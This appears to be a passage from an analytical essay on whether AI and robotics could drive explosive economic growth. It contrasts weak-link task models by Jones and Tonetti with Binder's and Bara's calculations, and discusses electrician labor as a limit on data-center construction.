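For data centers, the limit set by the remaining human work is still fairly high. If machines did everything except the electricians' work, a fifth of US electricians could wire about 180 GW of data centers a year at CSIS's hours per megawatt, or 40 to 80 GW at the union's figures for Hyperion. The AI 2027 scenario needs about 23 GW a year for the whole world. The remaining human work would therefore limit construction much less than the size of today's crews does, provided that machines did the rest.

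### Economists' models of tasks that machines can't do

Economists who expect slower growth model the same problem more formally. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat the economy as many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. Every task is essential, so output is limited by the scarcest ones, which they call weak links.

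In this setting, even infinite productivity can achieve surprisingly little. If machines became infinitely good at tasks that make up a share c of all costs, and nothing else changed, output would grow by a factor of

(1/(1 − c))^(s/(1 − s))

where s is the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti put the cognitive work that AI might take over at a third of US output. Doing all of it for free and without limit would raise output by less than a fifth. Doing the same for 95% of the economy would raise it 3.6-fold.

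With 5% of tasks left for people, Binder gets 20-fold growth because the freed workers move into those tasks, whereas Jones and Tonetti's 3.6-fold figure assumes that workers stay where they were. Elsewhere, Jones and Tonetti's model does include this movement, with labor concentrating on fewer tasks as machines take over the others. If everyone is equally good at every task, and people did all the work at the start, each remaining task gets 20 times as many workers. Multiplying this by the 3.6 gives about 72-fold growth. Binder's figure is more cautious because it allows no substitution between tasks. In both models growth then slows, in Jones and Tonetti's case to the rate at which people get better at their jobs, which they set at 0.5% a year.

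Growth rises slowly in Jones and Tonetti's forecasts mainly because of weak links. Even after machines have taken over most tasks, output still depends on the few that people do, and people improve slowly. Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. In one, automation continues as it has in American business since 1950, and economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the other, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has. Growth is then about 6% in 2030 and nearly 10% in 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people must always do some of the tasks. Both simulations rely on shaky estimates of past automation, which Jones and Tonetti made by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a measurement they call "heroic".

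Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, applies the idea directly to physical work. The economist Pascual Restrepo had modeled an economy in which AI can do any task if it has enough compute, so that labor's share of income eventually falls to zero. Bara assumes that physical tasks need vastly more compute than cognitive ones, and that machines can never do some of them. If b is the weight of physical work in the economy, then

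growth of output = (1 − b) × growth of compute + b × growth of human labor and its productivity

and workers keep a share b of all income. With a b of one half, output grows about half as fast as compute. That is slower than in Restrepo's model, but there is no ceiling, because Bara lets cognitive work partly replace physical work.

Bara's numerical example suggests that physical work would not be automated for 92 years, but it appears to contain a mistake. The example starts with world compute of 10^22 operations per year, while Bara elsewhere gives world capacity as 10^22 operations per second, which is about 30 million times as much. With the per-second figure, there would be enough compute to automate physical work after about six years. If automation takes longer, the cause will be limitations in robot hands, sensors and training data more than a shortage of chips.

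### The assumption that separates the two sides

When machines can do every task, growth explodes in both of Jones and Tonetti's simulated futures and in Binder's calculation. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, writes that faster growth requires automating "the vast majority of the weak links", so the large gains come later. Binder answers that a forecast of slow growth amounts to a forecast that full automation won't happen, and that this is "a claim about technology rather than economics".

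The disagreement is mostly about whether and when general-purpose robots will arrive. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones on an investor's blog, attributes nearly all of the gap between the two forecasts to the timing of such robots. The blogger expects robots that match a typical human worker around the end of this decade and economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, and reads the slower of Jones's futures as putting such robots in the 2040s or later. The low elasticity produces most of the slow growth in Jones's model, but the blogger argues that it stops mattering once people no longer do the scarcest tasks.

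The blogger's early date assumes that AI will improve at physical tasks as steadily as it has at software tasks, and that robot hardware needs only ordinary engineering. Results from construction sites in 2026 give these assumptions mixed support. Robots have become good at drilling and digging but have barely started on cable work.

Jones and Tonetti say people will probably still do some kinds of work for decades, such as caring for a confused patient at night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sports. Most of these could hold back the economy as a whole without holding back compute, because building a fab doesn't require them. Rewiring is the exception, since every data center needs electricians, though wiring a new building is easier than rewiring an old one.
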